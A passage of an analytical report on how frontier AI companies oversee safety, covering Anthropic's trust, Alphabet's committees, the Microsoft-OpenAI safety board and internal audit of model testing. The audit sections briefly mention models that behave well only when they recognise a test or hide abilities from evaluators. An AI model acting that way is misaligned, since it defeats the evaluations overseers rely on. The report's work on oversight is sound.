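The governance section also does not separately require Anthropic to tell directors about a serious accident. The next Risk Report must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, but it could be up to six months away. Anthropic may well have told its board about the intrusions immediately, but if a rule required it to notify the safety and risk committee within a day, notification would not depend on management's judgement.

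### Is the trust a real check?

The early doubts were about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The author was later encouraged that the trust would elect three of the then five directors, but still worried about investors' power over the trust.

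Anthropic answered much of this criticism by filing the trust agreement and its proposed charter with its registration statement. The filing also shifted the concern away from outside investors, who cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Employees own shares too, so they might hesitate to support trustees who wanted an expensive delay.

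Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point, according to HeadTopics. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

Others have more confidence in the design. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as an addition to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. That status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, and the trust gives people without a financial stake a say in choosing them. Sharma calls the right to elect a board majority "substantial institutional power". The trust has already used its right to elect directors, according to its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who credits it with appointing the technology executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix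 co-founder Reed Hastings, now the lead independent director.

After the failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. No share structure prevents staff from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did, though Israel may be right that trustees who choose directors are less likely to cause a sudden crisis. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees would not need to make threats, because they could use their votes.

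The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. The trust seems to offer strong protection against investors who want Anthropic to abandon its mission, but weaker protection against the founders, who run the company, hold the RSO post and have a say over the seventh director. An employee whose safety report is unwelcome is more likely to be in conflict with the founders than with investors.

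### Pressure after the listing

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the registration statement plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. He notes that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

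Sharma suggests a practical test in which the finance chief calculates, before a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably afford such a delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the share sale. Its commitments for computing and other purchases due within 12 months came to $69.8 billion, roughly a third of the two sums combined. But its total commitments came to about $895 billion, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing quickly. A long slowdown could therefore threaten the company, and executives would know that when they read a worrying test result.

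If management ignored the trust, few outsiders could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. At Anthropic's size, that would require a holding worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have their own rights to enforce the agreement, so in most disputes the trustees would have to bring the case.

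## How do Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia arrange it?

At Google, Microsoft and Meta, managers decide whether to release a model. Directors supervise those managers, but none of the three appears to have a board committee like OpenAI's, which has explicit power to halt a release. It is less clear who decides at xAI and Nvidia. Google's parent company, Alphabet, created a board committee for risk and compliance in 2025 after shareholders sued, but AI safety is only loosely part of its job.

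### Who approves a release

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers, including these five, as of December 2025. The table's last column comes from this paper. The other entries on Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia reflect documents from 2025 or earlier, which the companies may have revised. A dash means it is unclear whether the company has disclosed the information.

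| Company | Who decides on a release | Whom they answer to | Board oversight of AI safety | Internal audit in the safety framework | Conditions for halting release / development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Apparently management | Full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee "as needed" | Not mentioned in the governance section | Yes / yes |
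| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Management | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Mentioned | Yes / yes |
| Meta | A leadership team | Management | – | – | Yes / yes |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | Yes / no |
| Nvidia | – (risk teams can intervene) | – | – | – | No / yes |

Microsoft's 2025 framework puts safety decisions under the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit and board oversight, so its auditors have grounds to check whether a release followed the rules. But the executives who make the final decision also run the AI governance program, and the recommendation they receive sets out the case for release. An evaluator who disagreed would need another way to reach a board member.

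Meta's leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Meta also promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. Meta does have an independent board committee for privacy, which a regulator's order required.

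METR found that xAI had set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, while Nvidia had set conditions for halting development but not for halting a release. The xAI framework also describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", so it is not obliged to use them. METR counted all twelve developers as having accountability measures, but it only required that they intend to set up both internal and external oversight. A company could meet that standard without letting anyone report to an independent director.

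### Google's unnamed decision-maker

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework does not identify that function. It is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names as the body that approves model releases. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and a vice president chair the council, according to the laboratory's *Responsibility & Safety*.

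The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a single paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but does not specify who receives an escalated concern. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism seems fair, because a reader cannot tell whether a disputed test result stops with a vice president or reaches a board director.

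If the invented evaluator worked at Google, her 94 per cent result would presumably go to the Launch Review forum. The forum could weigh it against the safeguards on competitors' models, because Google may treat a release as less risky if similar models with weaker protections are already public. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this argument needs approval from the board and the trust, whereas Google's framework leaves it to the unnamed governance function.

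Directors do take part in one other body, the AGI Futures Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) The council makes recommendations to the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities. This gives some directors regular contact with the subject, but the council only advises, and it includes the senior Google managers whose work the directors supervise.

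### The shareholder settlement at Alphabet

Two American public pension funds sued Alphabet's directors and executives on the company's behalf. They alleged that the board had failed for more than a decade to control the risk that Google was breaking competition law. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the funds' lawyers, describes the terms of the settlement:

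- Alphabet will spend $500 million on compliance within ten years.
- A new board committee will oversee risk and compliance, taking over work from the audit committee.
- Two committees of executives will set compliance strategy and carry it out.
- Compliance staff will work with product teams but belong to a central organisation, under a program called RegReady.
- Alphabet will keep employees' chat messages beyond the usual 24 hours once a lawsuit requires it to preserve evidence.

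Compliance Week's *Google’s $500M compliance overhaul may fall short amid antitrust fallout* warned that the investment might not be enough. The sum is less impressive than it looks because Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not $500 million more than before, as Judge Rita Lin pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025).

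At a hearing the next month, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Alphabet's lawyer said that RegReady had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. Spread evenly, the promised money comes to $50 million a year, well below the 2024 figure. The lawyer expected Alphabet to spend it much faster, but did not promise this. He also said that the board could choose how to use the money, and that most of it might go to complying with European AI regulation. That could help pay for safety work, but the settlement reserves none of the money for it.

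Lin concluded that the board committee was the real gain, and lawyers for both sides agreed. The two sides had argued about it for a year and a half. Alphabet's lawyer called it a bigger fight than the money and doubted that the company would have accepted it without the lawsuit. This suggests that a company with ample cash may find it easier to promise compliance spending than to give directors a separate committee to hear about problems.

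The funds' lawyer described two failures that a committee might correct. Some warning signs never got beyond the product teams. Others, including European complaints about search contracts, appeared in the board's minutes, but he said nothing changed even after a fine of billions of dollars. He was arguing for his clients, so his account is not neutral. If he was right, a reporting line would have corrected only the first failure, because the directors already knew about some of the risks and did not act.

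### Executives below the committee

The Trust & Compliance Council, the more senior of the two executive committees, consists of people who report directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The other is a steering committee of vice presidents, which Alphabet's lawyer thought would meet every other month. Lin valued the seniority of the council's members, who could "raise the alarm". They could probably overrule a product team, but they would be in a weak position to challenge a decision by Pichai.

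Centralising compliance staff may do more for independence. YouTube's compliance staff, for example, used to work within YouTube, but RegReady moves their work to a central group. In the invented case, the equivalent change would move the evaluator out of the product head's department. The settlement makes this change for regulatory compliance, but not for the people who test Google DeepMind's models.

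The promise about chat messages is also limited to employees under a "litigation hold", an instruction to preserve evidence for a legal case, according to the funds' own lawyers. The lawyers presented it as a way to preserve whistleblowers' reports and warnings passed up the company. When no hold applies, a chat message warning about a model could still disappear after 24 hours, which is a good reason to put safety reports in a more permanent system.

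### A new committee with the audit committee's members

Alphabet adopted the committee's charter on 22 October 2025, about three weeks after the date set for the final hearing on the settlement. The charter, published as *Risk and Compliance Committee*, lets the committee investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to the company's records and employees, and hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact the committee personally at any time.

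That right of contact would help a head of compliance, but an evaluator several levels down might not count as a manager. The committee can recommend that the board approve the appointment of a risk or compliance executive "when necessary or appropriate", but its charter gives it no say in that person's pay or dismissal and no power to stop a product launch.

The lawyers had argued that directors on the old audit and compliance committee were too busy with accounts to give compliance enough attention. But the same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both the new committee and the audit committee, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The audit committee met thirteen times in 2025. The new committee met once in the ten weeks after its creation and must now meet at least four times a year.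 Washington also chairs the committee on executive pay and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce.

All three are independent under the stock exchange's rules. Under Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter, the committee oversees internal audit's independence and annual plan, and its chair meets the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter. One advantage of the overlap is that Ferguson, who chairs both committees, could ask the auditors to check something he had heard while chairing the other committee. But the audit committee's own responsibility for risk covers finance and infrastructure, and neither charter requires internal audit to examine how Google DeepMind tests its models.

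### Is AI safety part of the committee's job?

The new committee's charter does not mention AI, but it covers the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which is broad enough to include a dangerous model. However, it excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly, and Alphabet told shareholders in April 2026 that its full board has ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk. The committee helps with AI risks "as needed", but it is unclear who decides when its help is needed.

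The committee's duty to oversee Alphabet's compliance with applicable laws gives it a firmer reason to look at AI safety. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a serious breach of the *Frontier Safety Framework* should fall within the committee's responsibilities, though an unwise release that followed the framework might not.

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' shareholder proposal *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) asked Alphabet to write responsibility for AI into the charter of what was then its audit and compliance committee. In 2026, the board opposed another proposal on AI oversight, arguing that AI affects almost everything Alphabet does, that the whole board discusses it regularly, and that broadly worded charters let committees adapt.

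This makes some sense, since the other directors could use a small committee as an excuse to stop paying attention. But Pichai and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold three of the board's ten seats, and an employee's complaint about a launch would be easier to discuss without them. The independent directors meet alone at each regular board meeting, but someone must first bring them the complaint. If the committee's charter named AI safety, employees and auditors would know where to send a report, and the full board could still discuss the strategy.

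### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's powerful new models for serious risks before public release. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors. Its members came from the two companies that wanted to release the models, so each company could check the other, but the board was not independent of management.

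In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India, without the joint safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged this in *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test by chance, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025). Management did not bring it up at a long board meeting, but an OpenAI employee mentioned it to one of the directors as he left. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

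There is no public evidence that the Indian test harmed anyone. It is still worrying as evidence about oversight, because the test went ahead without a required approval and nobody had to tell OpenAI's directors. Toner's request for documents did more than the formal procedure. Two simple controls would have helped. Engineers could have made access to the model depend on a recorded approval, and the joint board could have sent each decision to the directors of both companies.

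### After the White House Accord

All five companies except Microsoft signed the White House Accord. The documents described above predate it, so they show how the companies arranged oversight before the Accord. It is not yet established what any of them has changed since.

Alphabet could probably meet the promise of an independent board committee easily, by naming its Risk and Compliance Committee and adding AI to that committee's charter. The change would be worthwhile only if Alphabet also required that the committee receive unfavourable test results before a launch. xAI's committee would have more influence on the board of the parent company, SpaceX, than on a subsidiary's board. Microsoft already has a committee responsible for AI policy, but has made no promise under the Accord about what that committee must receive.

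Outsiders will be able to check some of this because Alphabet publishes its committees' charters with the date of the last revision. If the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter still does not mention AI after the January 2027 deadline for the committees' first meetings, the company will have to point to another document that covers AI oversight.

### What independent graders conclude

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known grades in its AI Safety Index, working with a panel of outside experts. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index included no grades for Microsoft or Nvidia.

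Governance and accountability is only one of the six subjects these grades cover, alongside others such as risk assessment and current harms, so Meta's D does not mean that experts examined its board and found it poor. The panel also relies largely on what companies publish or answer in a questionnaire, so it could underrate a company with good private arrangements or overrate one with an impressive charter that nobody follows. The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board might have looked good to such a panel in 2022, because the missing approval in India did not become public until 2024.

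## How could internal audit check an AI company's safety work?

Outside graders mostly rely on what a company publishes. Internal auditors could read the test logs, interview the evaluators, and check whether the company followed its own rules on a particular release. But they work for the company they are checking, so directors can trust their findings only if executives cannot control the auditors.

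### What the audit standards protect

Under the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive. It also approves a written charter that sets out what the auditors may examine and whom they report to.

The standards are weaker on pay, where the board only gives "input" to senior management. They do warn against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit.

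The IIA wants auditors to have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property they need. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the auditors are independent and report any incidents that may have compromised their independence, such as a manager pressing them to change a finding. If a dispute with executives threatens the auditors' ability to do their job, the head of audit must give the board the facts so it can decide whether to intervene.

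An independent assessor must review the internal auditors' work at least every five years, and the board should receive the complete results directly from the assessor.

These protections have a loophole. The head of audit, the board and senior management can agree that one of the board's supporting duties, such as meeting the auditors privately, is unnecessary. The head of audit must document why, and what will replace it. A newly hired head of audit at a company run by its founders might find it hard to refuse.

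### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that auditors could catch weaknesses in how developers test their models. A company may never test for a particular capability, or its laboratory results may not predict how the model behaves after release. A future model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, check how well early results predict later ones, and sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security.

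Internal audit would also give directors better information. Schuett treats OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as a cautionary example, but says it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed anything. He also suggests that employees could take safety concerns to the auditors, who are independent of management. Because the auditors work inside the company, sensitive details about a dangerous model would not have to be shared with outsiders.

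He names three limits:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months.
- **Capture.** Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so he recommends outside auditors as well.
- **Skill.** The benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad risk management and are willing to report it.

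He responds to the concern about friction by arguing that delay can be in a developer's own interest. He notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is a little weak, because those mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and safety auditors might not have been looking for them.

Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but they do not show that auditors can spot a poor test of whether a model can help make weapons.

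### What to audit

Schuett left open how a developer should set up internal audit. Gomez and colleagues address that question and compare audits at three levels, partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8 of the European code.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that refuse requests | Fast, as people find new ways around safeguards | High | Theft of the model |
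| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | How often the model's own safeguards fail |
| Governance | Who approves releases, how concerns reach the board | Slowest | Low | Technical failures behind sound procedures |

The credit-reporting company Equifax illustrates the last risk. It might have passed an audit that checked only its paperwork, because it had risk registers and policies for handling incidents. But it left known security flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

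Gomez and colleagues rate auditing at all three levels as the most durable and most expensive option. A company that wanted a favourable report at a low price would choose to audit governance alone, so directors should ask which levels an audit covered before relying on it.

### Who should do it

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. Its own auditors know how the teams really work and can examine secret material without taking it off the company's systems. People outside the company may still think it is judging its own work.

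An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent. But it knows less about the company, has to take sensitive material outside the company's control, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice.

Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. This takes more coordination, but the company can keep its most sensitive material among its own staff. The arrangement can also change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mix of in-house and outsourced work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

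The mixed model seems best for a frontier developer, provided the head of audit or a board committee chooses the specialists. If executives choose them, the specialists will be much less independent.

### How often

Auditors need one schedule for revising their plan and another for the audits themselves. The IIA requires them to reassess risks at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI companies also update the plan during the year, such as every quarter. These updates require few resources beyond the head of audit's time.

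The audits are harder to speed up. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would also take up more of the safety staff's time, because they have to find documents and answer questions while testing the next model.

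Quarterly or half-yearly audits therefore make most sense after a serious incident or for the fastest-changing risks. Auditors can also do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though it gives directors less certainty than a full audit. Software could run some checks continuously, such as confirming that every model the company releases is the version it tested.

Even a rapid review would come far too late to help the evaluator in the earlier example. Internal audit is better at checking whether a release procedure works across many launches than at settling a dispute about the next one.

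### Access to secret material

Auditors' conclusions depend on the evidence they can see. Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, but they mostly record what a company intends to do. Auditors can judge from written procedures whether a control is well designed, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow those procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

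The most sensitive material includes raw test results, system logs and the model's weights. Auditors cannot properly check a model without some of it, but a leak could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Only technical specialists see the most dangerous material.
- They work in a "clean room", where they can examine files but not copy them out.
- Their access expires, and the company limits how many queries they can make.

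OpenAI used the last of these when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the hidden reasoning of two models.

If auditors still cannot see enough, they should offer the board only "limited" assurance and explain what was missing. Directors should then ask who restricted the access. Security is a legitimate reason for restricting it, but an executive could also use it as an excuse to hide problems, so a board committee should settle disputes over access.

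### An invented audit of a release gate

Suppose a company has the 99 per cent rule from the earlier pathogen example and requires the head of safety testing to sign off each release. The head of internal audit includes this release gate in her annual plan because a failure could be catastrophic. The board's audit committee approves the plan, which sets aside 100 days of work for the audit, as Gomez and colleagues do for similar audits in their sample plan. Four auditors could finish in five weeks.

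The auditors choose the last five releases and request:

- the safety rules and the minutes of meetings about each release;
- the written test procedure;
- every test report, including drafts, and interviews with the evaluators;
- the raw test logs, and a digital fingerprint of each model tested and each model released.

They then carry out four tests:

1. They read the rule and ask whether it would stop a failing model if everyone obeyed it.
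2. They check that each sign-off came before the release.
3. They compare the fingerprints to see whether the company released the version it had tested.
4. They recalculate each refusal rate from the raw logs.

Four releases pass the audit. In the fifth, the dates and fingerprints are correct, but the sign-off records a refusal rate of 99.5 per cent and the auditors calculate 94 per cent. The evaluators had sent 2,000 requests, and the model refused 1,880. The product team then removed 110 of the 120 failures as "ambiguous", which left 1,880 refusals out of 1,890, and the head of safety testing saw only this higher rate.

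Nobody broke the rule, because it does not specify who can remove requests. The auditors missed this gap when they read the rule. The model is still in use, so the head of audit calls the chair of the audit committee that day. The final report follows two weeks later.

| Part of the report | What the board reads |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | The product team removed 110 failed requests without independent approval |
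| Effect | The company released a model that refused 94 per cent of the original requests, against a minimum of 99 |
| Urgent action | The head of safety testing repeats the full test within 7 days. If the model fails, the head of product strengthens the filters or withdraws it within 14 days |
| Lasting fix | By 31 March, the head of safety testing changes the rule so that only her team can remove requests, and must record why |
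| Management's response | Accepts both actions but disputes the rating, because the 110 requests were ambiguous |
| Follow-up | Auditors check the next two releases before they close the finding |

If the head of product misses the deadline, the auditors report that to the committee, and the directors can order the withdrawal.

### Too few people can judge the tests

Management may be right that the requests were ambiguous. To check, someone has to read all 110 requests and judge whether answering each one would have helped a person make a pathogen. An auditor trained in accounting cannot make that judgment, and the people who can may work for the head of safety testing.

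Schuett believes few candidates know both AI and internal audit. He gives no figures, but the shortage is plausible because internal audit has traditionally focused on finance and frontier AI is new. He recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. When he wrote in 2024, there was no established method for auditing frontier AI that either group could learn.

Auditors recruited from the safety team may also struggle to judge its work impartially. The IIA presumes that auditors are not objective about work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. But a year may not be long enough to become impartial about former colleagues, especially for someone who hopes to return to the team. At OpenAI, a borrowed safety specialist might return to a department that also does the research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, citing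 Wired, reports that the safety teams now answer to a vice president of research and safety.

The shortage is a weaker objection to audits of systems and governance, which can use established methods from computer security and corporate auditing. In the invented audit, comparing dates and recalculating percentages required no expertise in pathogens or machine learning. For the one narrow question that needed an expert, the company could hire an outside biosecurity specialist for a few days. It could mix the 110 requests with others so that the specialist would not know which ones the product team had removed.

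The objection remains strong for audits of the models themselves, because few people can judge whether evaluators drew out a model's full abilities or whether the model was hiding some of them. Outside specialists are also scarce, and those who depend on the company for income or access may hesitate to criticise it. Schuett suggests that AI tools could help auditors, but someone would then have to check the tools. Until more people have these skills, auditors should be willing to tell directors when they cannot reach a firm conclusion.

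### Who is hiring auditors

Schuett wrote in 2024 that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. OpenAI and Anthropic have since advertised for audit staff, but the advertisements mostly concern ordinary business risks.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, an advertisement for a job in its finance department, describes a team building internal audit "from the ground up". The risks it lists include cybersecurity, compliance and data, but not model safety, though the team could still decide to examine it. OpenAI's *Operations and Compliance Audit Leader* calls for at least 10 to 12 years' experience in fields such as internal audit, accounting and compliance. The person hired would support reporting to executives, regulators and the board.

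Anthropic's job advertisement *Head of IT SOX*, which came off a job site in May 2026, offered $300,000 to $360,000 a year for a post in its internal audit team. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law. The person hired would check the computer controls behind the company's accounts and, according to Anthropic, report on compliance to the board and its audit committee.

Neither company appears to have announced a chief audit executive for AI safety, although either could have appointed one privately. The emphasis on finance is understandable. Companies publicly traded in the United States must assess their financial controls, but the state AI laws do not require them to have internal auditors check how they approve a model. A board that wanted such checks could still add model safety to the auditors' charter and pay for the specialists the work requires.

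## Does reporting to the board change what risk officers and auditors do?

Most professional advice says auditors and compliance officers should answer to the board, but few researchers have measured whether this makes a difference. The best-known evidence comes from American banks in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, when a handful of banks whose chief risk officer answered to the board did much better than the rest. By contrast, internal auditors in an experiment reported less risk when their report went to directors. None of these studies covers AI companies.

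### Thirteen banks in the financial crisis

A chief risk officer oversees all the risks a bank takes, from bad loans to trading losses. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looks at how American banks had organised this job in 2006, before the crisis, and compares the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It uses regression to estimate the difference linked to one feature of a bank while holding others, such as size and capital, constant.

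The data include reporting lines for 85 of the larger banks. Shareholders' returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at comparable banks with neither reporting line. Profits showed the same pattern.

These differences are too large to be credible as the effect of the reporting line alone. Shareholders of the average bank in the group lost about 26 per cent. If the estimates measured only that effect, the same shareholders would have lost about 2 per cent with a reporting line to the board and about 54 per cent with one to the chief executive.

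The main weakness is that only seven banks had a chief risk officer who answered to the board, and only six had one who answered to the chief executive. The main regression also has 16 explanatory variables, which is a lot for 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a longer crisis period and other measures of performance, and the pattern held. But each check relied on largely the same thirteen banks, so it could not show whether those banks were typical.

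The study also suggests that directors may not always be more cautious than executives. Banks with a higher share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some regressions they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to make money for shareholders by taking risks that looked profitable until the crisis. A risk officer's warning to the board is unlikely to help if the directors want the bank to take the risk. However, the paper also cites a study of about 300 American banks in which independent directors were associated with better results.

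Having a board risk committee was associated with higher returns only if the committee met often. Other things equal, banks with a committee had returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Only about twenty banks had such a committee, so that threshold is very uncertain. Still, four meetings a year is also the minimum for Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee.

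### An index of rank, pay and attention

People often cite this study alongside a larger one, Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), as evidence for independent risk officers. The larger study scored the strength and independence of risk management at 72 listed American banking groups each year from 1994 to 2009. These groups held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score combines six components, weighted statistically by how they vary together.

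| Component | What it records | Average across groups and years |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The group has a chief risk officer or someone equivalent | 81% |
| Rank | That person is an executive officer | 40% |
| Top pay | That person is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
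| Directors' experience | At least one independent director on the committee that oversees risk has worked in finance | 31% |
| Committee activity | That committee met more often than the average committee that year | 44% |

None of the six indicators shows whom the risk officer reports to. Four measure the officer's standing among the executives, so an officer who reports only to the chief executive could still get the maximum score on them. The other two measure how well equipped and active the directors are.

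The pay figures are also partly guesses, because American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. Where the risk officer was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth. Where a group had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if they could find it. They argue that these assumptions make a link between the score and lower risk harder to find, which seems right, since the assumptions overstate the standing of weak or missing risk officers.

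The main outcome is "tail risk", the average loss on a group's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. A typical increase in the score (one standard deviation) went with a tail risk 5 to 13 per cent lower the following year, depending on the method. That is equivalent to a loss of between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent on a very bad day, compared with the average of 4.7 per cent. This difference is modest and much easier to believe than the one between Aebi's thirteen banks.

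Groups with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The evidence on what the groups did is weaker. Those with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted more fully for the groups' size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. The researchers found no clear difference in derivatives trading.

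Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012) tests one reporting line by adding to the score a seventh component that records whether the main risk committee of managers reports directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. The results hardly change. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because one component among seven may carry little weight, and a committee of managers is not the same as a risk officer.

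They also split the score into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the directors' oversight. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with a relatively well-paid officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with experienced directors and frequent meetings. Both studies found that banks did better in the crisis when a board committee met often. The findings on rank are less consistent, since Aebi and colleagues found that a seat among the top executives made no clear difference to share returns.

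The scores of individual banks show the limits of the index. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score before the crisis, and its bank failed in 2009. Wells Fargo had the highest and came through the crisis fairly well, but it later emerged that its staff had for years been opening accounts without customers' permission. A strong risk officer can apparently limit loan losses while misconduct continues elsewhere in the bank.

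### Would careful banks have done better anyway?

Companies choose their own reporting lines, which creates what researchers call a selection problem. A cautious bank may have its risk officer report to the board and also make safer loans, so the two would appear together even if the reporting line had no effect.

An invented example shows how large a gap in losses could appear even if the reporting line had no effect. Suppose ten careful banks each lose 10 per cent in a crisis and ten bold banks each lose 50 per cent. Six of the careful banks and one of the bold banks have a risk officer who reports to the board. These seven lose about 16 per cent on average, and the other thirteen lose about 38 per cent. The gap of 22 points is close to the 24 points that Aebi and colleagues found.

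They used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But they acknowledge that some unmeasured feature of a bank could explain both its reporting line and its performance, and that they had no good statistical tool for ruling this out. As one check, they controlled for each bank's performance in the market crisis of 1998, since a careful bank should have done well then too. Banks with a reporting line to the board still did better. However, among the 75 larger banks in this check, performance in 1998 did not clearly predict performance in 2007 and 2008, so it may have been a poor measure of how careful a bank was.

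Ellul and Yerramilli found direct signs that banks' attitudes to risk persist. Banking groups that suffered the worst days in 1998 had lower risk management scores over the next decade, and they did not respond by strengthening their controls more than other groups did. This fits the idea that banks willing to take large risks remain so and have weak risk officers.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer because it needs one, which would hide the officer's effect on risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also found some support for this, since groups that traded more derivatives and held less capital tended to have higher scores. The simple correlation between the score and tail risk was close to zero, and the link appeared only after they allowed for such differences.

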